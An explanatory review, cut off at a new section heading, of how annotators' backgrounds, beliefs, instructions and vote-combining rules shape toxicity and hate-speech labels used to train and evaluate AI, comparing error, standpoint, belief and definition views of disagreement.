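# How annotators' identity and culture shape the concept labels used to train and audit AI

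## How a human judgement becomes a concept label

Many AI systems learn to recognise concepts such as toxicity, anger or sarcasm from examples that people have judged. These people, called annotators or raters, read a comment or look at a face and decide whether it shows the concept. Each decision is a concept label, and the system learns to imitate these decisions on new material. The concept can also be as simple as "striped". Researchers also use concept labels after training, to test a system or to search its inner workings for the concept.

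Few people would disagree about whether a shirt is striped, but people of different backgrounds, beliefs and countries often disagree about whether a sentence is toxic or a face is angry. A label can therefore depend on whom the dataset's creators asked. This dependence may carry through into trained models, and from there into explanations of how the models work, but researchers have studied these later steps far less closely than the labels.

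### From a definition to a set of votes

In an invented example, someone replies to a Muslim reader under a news story about a mosque's building plans: "Of course you people would say that." The comment contains no slur or threat. Some readers will see it as ordinary bickering and others as a sneer at Muslims.

Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, has been the standard tool for scoring such comments for most of the past decade. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition requires both rudeness and likely departure, while the instructions to annotators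 accepted either one. An annotator who finds the mosque comment rude but cannot imagine anyone leaving over it should answer "not toxic" under the definition and "toxic" under the instructions.

Smaller changes of wording can matter too. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) asked crowdworkers whether a comment "may make you leave a discussion". This question is about the annotator's own reaction, whereas under the public definition annotators predict how other people will react. A non-Muslim annotator could reasonably answer the two questions differently for the mosque comment. Some datasets come with no definition at all. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found 23 without one.

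Next the creators recruit a rater pool, the group that each item's annotators come from. Pools are often small. Where creators give each item to only part of the pool, Wang and colleagues found pools of three to 50 people, usually with two annotators per item and at most five. Perspective's first model drew on more annotations, with ten for each of 100,000 comments. Recruitment can also narrow the range of opinion. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a common practice of choosing annotators by past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others. Filtering by disagreement can remove people with a minority reading before annotation begins.

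Annotators then judge each text, and their judgement can depend on the context they see. Perspective scored each text in isolation, as most classifiers of its period did. If annotators also see "Of course you people would say that" without the story above it, most of the sneer is lost. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators responded inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Munir and colleagues also found workers who gave the answer they believed the client wanted, to avoid losing money.

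### Combining the votes

Suppose five annotators judge the mosque comment and two call it toxic. If the creators combine the votes into a single majority label, that label is "not toxic". They could instead keep the proportion of "toxic" votes, 0.4. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes Perspective's labels this way, with six "toxic" votes out of ten giving 0.6. The creators could also release disaggregated labels, which list each annotator's vote.

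Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail at which a dataset's creators can release labels. For the mosque comment, a majority label hides the split between annotators, while a proportion shows that they disagreed. Anonymous individual votes let readers check whether the same two people dissent together across many comments. Readers can find out whether those two are Muslim only if the creators also release background information about the annotators.

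When dataset creators describe how they resolved disagreements between annotators, they usually report majority voting. Wang and colleagues counted 48 hate speech datasets that used a simple majority rule and 27 whose creators called in additional annotators. The creators of nine datasets discarded items on which annotators disagreed, which would have excluded the mosque comment.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, though some of them may have been careless. In a separate sentiment dataset that included annotators' backgrounds, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This gap is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group (a standard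 deviation of about 0.26). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The majority label therefore fitted many individuals badly, but there was weaker evidence that it fitted whole groups badly.

### What the rater pool does to a majority label

A calculation shows how much the annotator pool alone can affect a label. In a hypothetical example, members of group A call a post toxic 10% of the time and members of group B call it toxic 90% of the time. The dataset's creators draw five annotators at random from a large pool and take the majority vote.

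| Group B's share of the pool | Chance that one random annotator votes "toxic" | Chance that the majority label is "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 99% |

The middle column is a weighted average. With group B at 20%, it is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26. The last column is the probability that at least three of five such votes are "toxic". The post and the instructions are the same in every row.

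Majority voting also exaggerates the pool's leaning. At a 20% share, about a quarter of all votes are "toxic", but only a ninth of majority labels are. Adding annotators from the same pool makes this worse. With eleven per post instead of five, the chance of a "toxic" label drops from 11% to about 4%. A quota does not help either. If the creators guarantee exactly one annotator from group B among every five, the chance is about 5%, because that person needs at least two annotators from group A to agree. Disaggregated labels would preserve group B's judgement, which majority voting loses even when the group is represented in proportion to its size.

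### What an agreement score measures

Dataset creators often summarise how far their annotators agreed in one number, and Krippendorff's alpha is a common choice. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives the formula:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For a yes-or-no label, observed disagreement is how often two annotators' labels for the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) interprets negative values as systematic disagreement. The customary threshold for reliable labels is 0.80, which is demanding. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had researchers extract facts about annotation from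 published papers. The researchers' average alpha was 0.585, even though the task was not very emotive.

Carelessness, ambiguity and disagreement between groups can all produce the same alpha. Suppose half of all labels in a dataset are "toxic", so that two random labels differ half the time, and two labels on the same post differ 20% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. This could happen if every post is clear but each annotator mislabels about 11% of them. It could also happen if nobody makes mistakes, but 40% of the posts are so ambiguous that annotators are equally likely to choose either label. In a third case, nobody makes mistakes or is unsure, but two equal-sized groups give opposite labels on 40% of the posts. Better training or checking would help in the first case, but it is hard to see what training would aim to change in the third.

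In practice, these causes mix. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own and each other's explanations. Many labels failed this review, so the disagreement had included errors as well as genuine differences in interpretation. Missing answers can also look like disagreement. One annotator in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of the apparent disagreement came from those gaps. Alpha can account for missing answers, but only if the dataset's creators record "no answer" separately from "no emotion".

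The agreement score also depends on the team. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, although the task and guidelines were the same, and the make-up of the team explained most of the variation. A statistical model of disaggregated labels can give more information than a single score. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of items from the tendencies of annotators and from the interaction between the two. In its case study, stable annotator habits and alignments mattered more than ambiguous items. Theories disagree about what such patterns mean.

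### Where the label goes next

The combined labels usually train a model, whose scores can then be used to build and test other models, as Perspective's are. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective scores to filter text out of the material for training language models, and 61 used them to evaluate language models. If Perspective scores some kind of comment too high, the filter removes it, and an evaluation using the same scores then rates the model better for avoiding it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a Perspective score does not correspond to annotator agreement, so a score of 0.4 for the mosque comment would not mean that two people in five had objected.

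Labels can also help people inspect an existing model. A probe dataset is a set of labelled examples that researchers run through the model to find where or how it represents a concept. A concept vector is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that separates examples of the concept from other examples. If the mosque comment is in a probe dataset, its label affects where researchers look for "toxicity" in the model.

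### Three meanings of "bias"

People who work with labels use "bias" to mean at least three things, and a dataset can have any one of them without the others.

It can mean a skew between groups of annotators, as when Muslim annotators call the mosque comment toxic more often than other annotators do. It can also mean a departure from a stated definition, such as Jigsaw's change from "and" to "or". High agreement doesn't rule this out. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that annotators can share a reading that whoever wrote the guidelines never intended. Finally, it can mean harm to a group. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, so a filter that relied on the score could delete harmless text by or about gay people. It is unknown whether the annotators contributed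 to that score, because Jigsaw did not document who they were or how they worked.

From here on, "bias" without a qualifier means a skew between groups of annotators. It implies no verdict on which group is right.

### Who the annotators are

The typical annotator in research on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for text, has changed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. Crowdworkers did 46.7% of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 25.0% in papers from 2022 to 2025. The share done by students, experts, hired assistants and other specified groups rose from 32.2% to 53.1%.

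Commercial labelling is harder to observe. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes a map that connects 13 labelling firms to 141 corporate customers and to work sites in 31 countries. Its maker, Cunyan Ma, names Kenya, Indonesia and Colombia among the places where the work is sent, and does not consider the map comprehensive. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on underpaid Kenyan workers and the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for them. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers study their own workplaces, has contributors in countries including Venezuela, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany.

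Data workers in the United States also report poor conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers by a union group and the advocacy organisation TechEquity. Median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. A survey of that size by campaigners cannot represent the whole workforce, but when hurried, undertrained annotators make mistakes, an agreement score would not separate those mistakes from real differences of opinion. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes a better-paid tier that draws on laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some annotators now mainly check labels that a machine has proposed.

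People who use labelled data usually learn little about who labelled it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined annotation tasks in papers from 2022 to 2025 and found that researchers reported annotators' age for 7.3% of tasks, gender for 8.3%, nation of origin for 2.9% and political orientation for 0.7%. These rates may overstate reporting across the field, since the search favoured papers that featured annotation prominently. Creators of hate speech datasets report more, but 78 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey still had no demographic information about annotators. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) audited 16 resources used to evaluate finished models and found that information about annotators was among the less consistently documented items.

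Privacy is one good reason to withhold details about annotators. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, describes its nine annotators, three each from India, Kenya and Nigeria, only by country team because individual details could have identified them. The paper also acknowledges that panels of three are too small to tie any disagreement to a demographic trait.

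## Four views of why annotators disagree

Suppose again that two of five annotators call the mosque comment toxic. Somebody may have made a mistake. Perhaps the two are Muslims who recognise a kind of sneer that has never been aimed at the other three. They may instead be people who worry about online abuse, a concern not all Muslims share. Or the main cause may be the instructions, which defined "toxic" so loosely that both answers were reasonable.

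Researchers have developed each of these explanations into a general view of annotator disagreement. We call them the error view, the standpoint view, the belief view and the definition view. Few people hold only one, but the views lead to different choices about whom to hire, what to ask and how to handle a split vote.

### The error view

On the error view, every item has a right label and annotators sometimes miss it. This view is easiest to defend in medicine. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) deals with patient records, where observers can record different answers to a question that has one true answer. The paper shows how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answer, which is often unavailable.

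Their method first estimates each item's correct label from the annotators' votes. It then compares each annotator's labels with those estimates to calculate error rates, and estimates the correct labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates. The last two steps repeat until a stopping rule is met. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used this method to settle on one label per video.

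The weighting follows from Bayes' rule. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) gives the formula, which in words is:

P(true label is k, given the votes) ∝ P(k) × P(first annotator's vote, if k is true) × P(second annotator's vote, if k is true) × …

Here P(k) is the estimated share of items whose true label is k, and the other terms come from the annotators' estimated error rates. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results for all possible labels are scaled to add up to 1.

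This can improve on majority voting, so someone can hold the error view without thinking the majority is always right. Suppose the loop estimates that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. On a new post, the first votes "toxic" and the other two vote "not toxic". If toxic and non-toxic posts are equally common, the odds that the post is toxic are (0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or about 8.4 to 1, despite the majority vote.

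The method goes wrong when a minority differs from everyone else in a consistent way. Suppose ten annotators label 100 posts. Eight agree on every post. The other two agree with them on 80 posts but call the remaining 20 toxic, while the eight do not. The loop starts from the majority's labels, so it scores the eight as 100% accurate and the other two as 80% accurate.

If each annotator has a single accuracy score, and the score for the eight is rounded down to 99% to keep the odds finite, each of their votes multiplies the odds of the label they chose by 99 (0.99/0.01). A dissenter's vote multiplies the odds by only 4 (0.8/0.2). On a disputed post, the odds against "toxic" are then 99⁸ ÷ 4², or more than 100 trillion to one. The eight-to-two vote has become a near certainty, and further rounds of the loop will not change it.

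The two dissenters would get the same 80% if they had each mislabelled 20 posts through carelessness. A person looking at the votes could tell these cases apart, because two annotators who erred at random on a fifth of the posts would both err on only about four of the 100, whereas these two dissent on the same 20. The model cannot use that clue because it assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out, that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed and that an annotator's response depends on an item only through its true label. An annotator who reads most posts as others do, but reads posts about Muslims differently, breaks both assumptions. The score also depends on who is in the pool. If eight of the ten had shared the dissenters' reading, the method would have given the other two annotators the 80%.

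Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace part of the confusion about annotator disagreement to two meanings of "bias". In statistics, an annotator is biased if their labels are far from the true value. If the average label is treated as the truth, anyone who dissents is biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator from the community under discussion may know more about a post's context than the others do, and the average may then reflect the others' prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues also doubt that a true label always exists, because a task can be too vague to have one, and reasonable people who understand a task perfectly can still disagree.

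Defenders of the error view rightly point out that much disagreement is error, as shown by the annotators who contradict themselves about a quarter of the time. They can also point out that statisticians have relaxed the original assumptions. Xu and Jurgens describe later models that allow for difficult items, for annotators who are better at some topics than others, and for a separate true label in each demographic group. The last kind of model keeps the mathematics but gives up the claim that one label is right for everyone. One way to keep that claim is to write a rule that creates a right answer.

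### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, a dataset's creators write down one belief about what counts as, say, hate speech, and annotators apply it regardless of their own views, so disagreement between annotators is a fault. In descriptive annotation, the creators ask annotators for their own opinions and treat the labels as a kind of survey, in which disagreement can be a finding.

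To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. They deliberately chose difficult posts, all of which an earlier panel of three annotators had disagreed on. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but covers more than two annotators.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
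|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition described hate speech as abusive and targeted at a protected group or its members. Annotators who received it agreed with each other no more than those who gave a personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. People given a brief definition apparently fall back on their own views. Annotators for many datasets get little more than a brief definition, so their labels may reflect personal opinion more than the datasets' creators intended.

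One practical reason for prescriptive annotation is that a social media company has to apply one policy to everybody, and a model trained on a mixture of private opinions will not apply it consistently. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation. Disagreement then helps with quality control, because it means either that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Written guidelines are also easier to challenge than a majority vote, since Muslim readers who find that they overlook indirect insults can point to the passage at fault. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) would make this easier by having annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, which is normally not kept once the label is entered.

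Prescriptive annotation has drawbacks, which Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. Good guidelines are hard to write and take a long time to read; the set that Facebook's moderators were using when it leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. No guidelines cover every case, so annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. Above all, somebody has to choose the rules. Agreement of 94% means that 20 people could follow the guidelines, not that the guidelines defined hate speech correctly. If the guidelines had exempted veiled insults, all 20 might have labelled the mosque comment as not hateful.

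Descriptive annotation avoids that choice but needs far more people. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One earlier study recruited 641, but for only 15 texts. They mainly criticize datasets whose creators never decide between the two approaches, because the labels then represent neither a population's opinions nor a consistent rule. They examined 11 datasets of abusive language and judged only five to be very close to either approach.

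### The standpoint view

On the standpoint view, people's position in society affects what they can notice, and people targeted by hostile speech are better able than others to recognise it. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Subjective Isms?*. They draw on standpoint theory, which the philosopher Sandra Harding set out in 1991, to argue that annotators are largely competent only within their own lived experience. They cite a finding that white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They believe that guidelines, however careful, cannot substitute for a lifetime of experience.

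Cercas Curry and colleagues separate hate from offence. Offence is a personal reaction that only the person who feels it can report. Whether a statement is sexist or racist depends on whether it carries a stereotype that exists in a particular society at a particular time, and an annotator can be wrong about that. Someone who sees nothing wrong with "women need to be protected" may be failing to recognise a stereotype because it sounds like a compliment. So this form of the standpoint view, like the error view, holds that there is a right label, but the two views differ on who is likely to get it right. In the example of the ten annotators, the eight might have made all the mistakes.

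*The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes such a case from Bangladesh. Ahmed's team watched three Hindu and three Muslim annotators rate more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity on a scale from one to ten. One post declared that hijab and peace were hard to combine and that readers should ban one of them. It named no individual and threatened no violence, and the rating rules suggested a score of two or three. The young woman rating it read it as a threat to eliminate a community, of a kind that had preceded real bloodshed. If she was right, it was because she knew what such sentences had led to, which an equally well-meaning outsider would not have known. But a single case cannot show how often insiders have such knowledge, or how often they see a threat where none exists.

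The most serious difficulty for the standpoint view is that in-group annotators who label more posts as hateful than others do may be noticing more hate or may be applying a lower threshold. A difference in labelling rates doesn't show which. Cercas Curry and colleagues have a possible answer, since they hold that stereotypes are observable and that researchers can catalogue those that circulate in a society. Researchers could then check whether the posts that only in-group annotators flag contain documented stereotypes more often than posts that nobody flags. This check would be only partly independent, because the catalogue would depend on whom the researchers asked.

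A second difficulty is that members of a group disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies reclaimed slurs, words that members of a targeted group have taken up for their own use. It hypothesizes that agreement about texts containing slurs is low even within communities, and argues for going beyond simple in-group and out-group strategies. If a gay annotator in his sixties and one in his twenties disagree about such a word, a dataset's creators cannot use shared identity to decide whose label to keep. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to recruit people with the right standpoint for every item, or even to know what that standpoint would be. They suggest letting annotators mark items that they lack the experience to judge. Their argument allows for some disagreement within groups, because it only requires that lived experience improve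 people's judgement on average. It would be hard to defend if members of the targeted group were no more consistent or perceptive than anybody else.

There is also some evidence on whether outsiders can learn to see what insiders see. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Sap and others (2019) in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech annotation but did not reliably eliminate it. The reduction suggests that missing information caused part of the bias. The rest could equally come from a lack of experience that no prompt supplies or from attitudes that information does not change.

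### The belief view

On the belief view, labels depend mainly on individual annotators' attitudes and experiences. Demographic groups are a rough substitute for these, so knowing what an annotator thinks about race is more informative than knowing that the annotator is white. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) collects earlier findings that people's perception of hate speech may vary with their racial attitudes, their empathy and the value they place on free speech. In one of these studies, people with more anti-Black prejudice were more inclined to defend hate speech against Black people as free expression and less inclined to regard it as a hate crime.

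A difference between groups can be real and still be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose that annotators who consider online abuse a serious problem call a certain post toxic 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 10% of the time. If five in eight members of group B hold that opinion and three in eight members of group A do, group B will call the post toxic 60% of the time and group A 40% of the time. Guessing an annotator's label from their group will then be right 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while guessing from their opinion will be right 90% of the time. Once the opinion is known, also knowing the group doesn't improve the guess.

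Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual will do from the average of a group. Like Fleisig and colleagues, they cite studies in which demographic traits predicted labels poorly or only for some tasks. In one study that Fleisig and colleagues describe, race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. Annotators' social media use and their opinion of whether toxic content was a problem helped a great deal.

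One objection to the belief view is that group membership can itself shape beliefs. In the invented example, members of group B may take abuse seriously because they have received so much of it. Group membership would then affect the labels through belief. A statistical model that included both would attribute the whole effect to belief, and a careless reader would conclude that group membership did not matter. The standpoint view and the belief view can therefore fit the same labels. To separate them, researchers would need to know what produced the beliefs, and they can seldom learn that from a survey taken at the time of annotation.

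Holders of the belief view can reply that dataset creators can recruit annotators without first settling where beliefs come from. In the example, an annotator chosen for belonging to group B has a 60% chance of calling the post toxic, while one chosen for taking abuse seriously has a 90% chance, whatever the origin of that belief. Dataset creators who want a particular perspective would do better to ask about it directly. Fleisig and colleagues favour collecting information on whatever is likely to divide annotators on the task at hand. They still want people of different backgrounds in the pool, even where background predicts little, because they consider it important for fairness that those people have a say.

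### Where perspectivism fits

Perspectivism is mainly a position on what to do with differing labels, and people can hold it for different reasons. Its best-known statement is by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023). An earlier version, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Weak perspectivists consult several people and then settle on a single label, by a vote or in a meeting. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels and use them to train and test the model. "Perspectivism" on its own usually refers to the strong form.

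Basile and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum according to how much people's judgements agree, and regard pure objectivity and pure subjectivity as extremes that no real task reaches. They extend the argument to medicine, where the error view seems most natural, citing a kappa of only 0.25 for agreement in grading ovarian cancer slides. That figure shows that specialists can be very unreliable, but not that the slides have no correct grade. Still, decision-makers can use the knowledge that experts would have disagreed about a case, which a single label hides.

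The standpoint view and the belief view both give a reason to keep every label, but they differ over what the labels represent. Someone who takes the standpoint view will want to know how Muslim annotators as a group judged the mosque comment, while someone who takes the belief view will treat each annotator separately. Basile and colleagues allow for both approaches. They describe an experiment that clustered hate speech annotators by how similarly they had voted, without using any information about who they were. The clusters gave clues to the annotators' social and demographic backgrounds.

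Strong perspectivism and the standpoint view can also conflict. Cercas Curry and colleagues object that treating every annotator's view as valid gives racists' and sexists' views on racism and sexism the same standing as anyone else's. They want the judgement of a minority with relevant experience of misogyny to count for more than that of a majority without it. A perspectivist can answer that keeping a label does not mean endorsing it, and that whoever uses the dataset can weight the labels as they like. But someone must then choose the weights, and Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, criticise its practitioners for leaving this choice unstated. They add that most perspectivist work still tests its models against averaged labels, which reintroduces a single answer at evaluation.

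The other weakness of keeping every label is that careless mistakes are kept too. Basile and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity among their open problems. As partial solutions, Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items on which no attentive person could disagree, and checking whether annotators give the same answer when shown an item again. In the example with ten annotators, the creators could show the two dissenters the 20 disputed posts again a month later. The dissenters would mostly repeat answers that came from a settled reading and change those that were random slips. The test would catch inattention, but not a settled reading that is mistaken.

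Cost is another obstacle. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for a yes-or-no label so that a significant majority can emerge, but most of the 11 datasets that Röttger and colleagues examined had at most about three annotators per item.

### The definition view

The positions so far all attribute disagreement to the annotators. According to the definition view, whoever names the categories, writes the instructions and pays for the work decides most of the outcome before an annotator sees the first item. There are two arguments for this view, one about power in the workplace and the other about measurement.

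Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. For one project in Sofia, the client wanted photographs of people labeled for a facial recognition product. It told annotators to draw a box around each face and assign it a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. Nearly all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no separate category for Middle Eastern people. Different annotators might have sorted some faces differently, but they could not have added a category, because the client set the list.

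The annotators did not object. The annotator who managed the project told the researchers that the work was easy and that nobody had asked a question about it. Miceli and colleagues interpret this through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose categories so that they seem natural. When annotators were in doubt, they usually asked a superior, who could pass the question up to the client. Staff at both companies described quality in similar terms, as doing what the client expects. One reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded that she had been wrong all along.

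A prospective client of the Buenos Aires company asked annotators to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station, but gave no instructions and left them to choose the categories. The annotators found this freedom uncomfortable. They were unsure whether SUVs counted as cars and whether ambulances needed their own category. The quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most, so the client's preferences guided the labels even though the client had not stated any.

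Work through online platforms can be stricter still. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) examined 210 sets of instructions and drew on 55 interviews, most of them with data workers in Argentina and Venezuela. Some instructions included threats to ban workers from the task. One assignment, titled "Identify Racism", let workers answer only that a post was racist, that it was not, or that they could not tell. Under such conditions, a high agreement score may partly measure obedience. Ahmed's account from Bangladesh is consistent with this, since the annotator who saw a threat in the post about the hijab had to score it under rules that favoured a low number. If this happens often, datasets understate how much annotators disagree.

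The measurement view comes from social science, where researchers have long studied things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued for applying social scientists' measurement methods to machine learning. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a four-level framework for evaluating generative AI. The "background concept" is the full range of meanings people attach to a word such as "toxic". The "systematized concept" is the particular meaning researchers adopt, defined in terms of things they can observe. Measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines and rules for combining votes, put that meaning into practice. The measurements are the resulting labels or scores.

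In their running example, Wallach and colleagues want to measure text that demeans social groups. An ordinary definition, such as text with dehumanising associations, leaves much open to interpretation. They therefore break it down into patterns of language that annotators can count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Members of the groups concerned can dispute the list before annotation begins. Some might want to add calling disabled people "inspirational", which an outsider might not see as demeaning.

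Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, whose crowdworkers had only general definitions of a stereotype. These definitions did not settle whether a generalisation about a group is still a stereotype if it is statistically true, so each worker had to decide. Two workers who decided differently would produce different labels even if they read every sentence in the same way. Their disagreement would look like a difference in perception, but it would come from a question the researchers had left open.

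For the mosque comment, one systematized concept of toxicity might include any remark that treats a person only as a member of their religion. The phrase "you people" would meet that definition, so most annotators would probably label the comment "toxic". Another concept might require a slur or a threat, and most would label the comment "not toxic". Either rule would probably produce more agreement than the original instructions did. People would still argue about which rule to choose, but those who never work as annotators could join that argument.

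Experiments support the definition view. Röttger and colleagues found that replacing a short definition with detailed guidelines raised agreement on the same posts from 72.5% to 93.7%. Fleisig and colleagues describe another study, in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features that would break it, so presenting the question as a matter of rules was enough to change the answers.

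The same experiment by Röttger and colleagues also supplies the best objection to this view. Annotators given the short definition all had the same instructions, yet they agreed little more than chance would predict. Instructions determine the labels only when they are detailed, and for many datasets they are not. The fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues is also limited as evidence about labels, because it closely documented who had the authority to decide but did not compare the labels that different instructions or annotators would have produced.

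Someone who holds the definition view can answer that leaving a concept vague is also a decision by the creators. It lets whoever is in the rater pool decide what the concept means, and the creators also choose the pool, the answer options and the rule for combining votes. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it weakens the view as an explanation of the labels, because if annotators decide what a vague concept means, their backgrounds and beliefs matter. Wallach and colleagues accept that the choice of annotators matters. They write that even with an explicit concept, researchers must still choose between linguists, members of the groups concerned and crowdworkers, who bring different strengths.

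A more practical objection is that researchers already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that this tests only one narrow kind of validity. The check is also circular when the labels themselves are in dispute, because a toxicity classifier can reproduce its annotators' votes perfectly even if those votes don't measure toxicity.

### Questions that evidence could settle

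The four views disagree partly about values, such as whether the people a decision affects most should have the larger say in it. Much of the rest of the disagreement is factual, starting with how large the differences between groups are. An average over a whole dataset can hide large differences on particular kinds of item. The two dissenters in the example agreed with everyone else on 80% of the posts, but the other 20% might be all the posts about one religion. Large differences on particular kinds of item would favour the standpoint view over the error view, while differences scattered evenly across items would suggest carelessness.

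It is harder to explain why annotators disagree than to measure how much they disagree. Comparing annotators who share a belief but belong to different groups can help separate the belief view from the standpoint view, although the comparison is limited by the question of where beliefs come from. Testing the definition view requires changing the instructions while keeping the annotator pool the same. An experiment that varied both the pool and the instructions could show which affects the labels more.

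Even a large and well-understood difference in labels might have little effect on AI systems. Basile and colleagues assume that a model reproduces its annotators' judgements. It might instead learn something cruder than any annotator's concept, for example that certain words are bad, and behave much the same whoever labelled its training data. The effect on explanations is also uncertain. If two groups label a probe dataset differently, the concept vectors computed from their labels may point in different directions, or may barely differ because the groups disagree about only a few examples.

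Estimating error rates, recruiting in-group annotators, keeping every label and rewriting the definition are all feasible remedies, and each makes most sense under a different view. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three interventions made after annotation, using HateXplain, a hate speech dataset that records which community each post targets. None of them recovered accuracy on contested posts, and the paper concludes that improvement has to come from better representation among the annotators. The results are a reason to doubt those three interventions, but only a trial with different annotators could show that better representation would have worked better.

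## Toxicity and offensiveness labels across groups and countries

Annotators from different groups label the same posts differently. The gaps are mostly small when averaged over a whole dataset, but on posts about a particular group or posts that require local knowledge, they can be large enough to reverse the majority label. Many of the comparisons, though, use only three to five annotators per group for each post, so few that chance alone can reverse the majority label.

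### Racism, dialect and swearing

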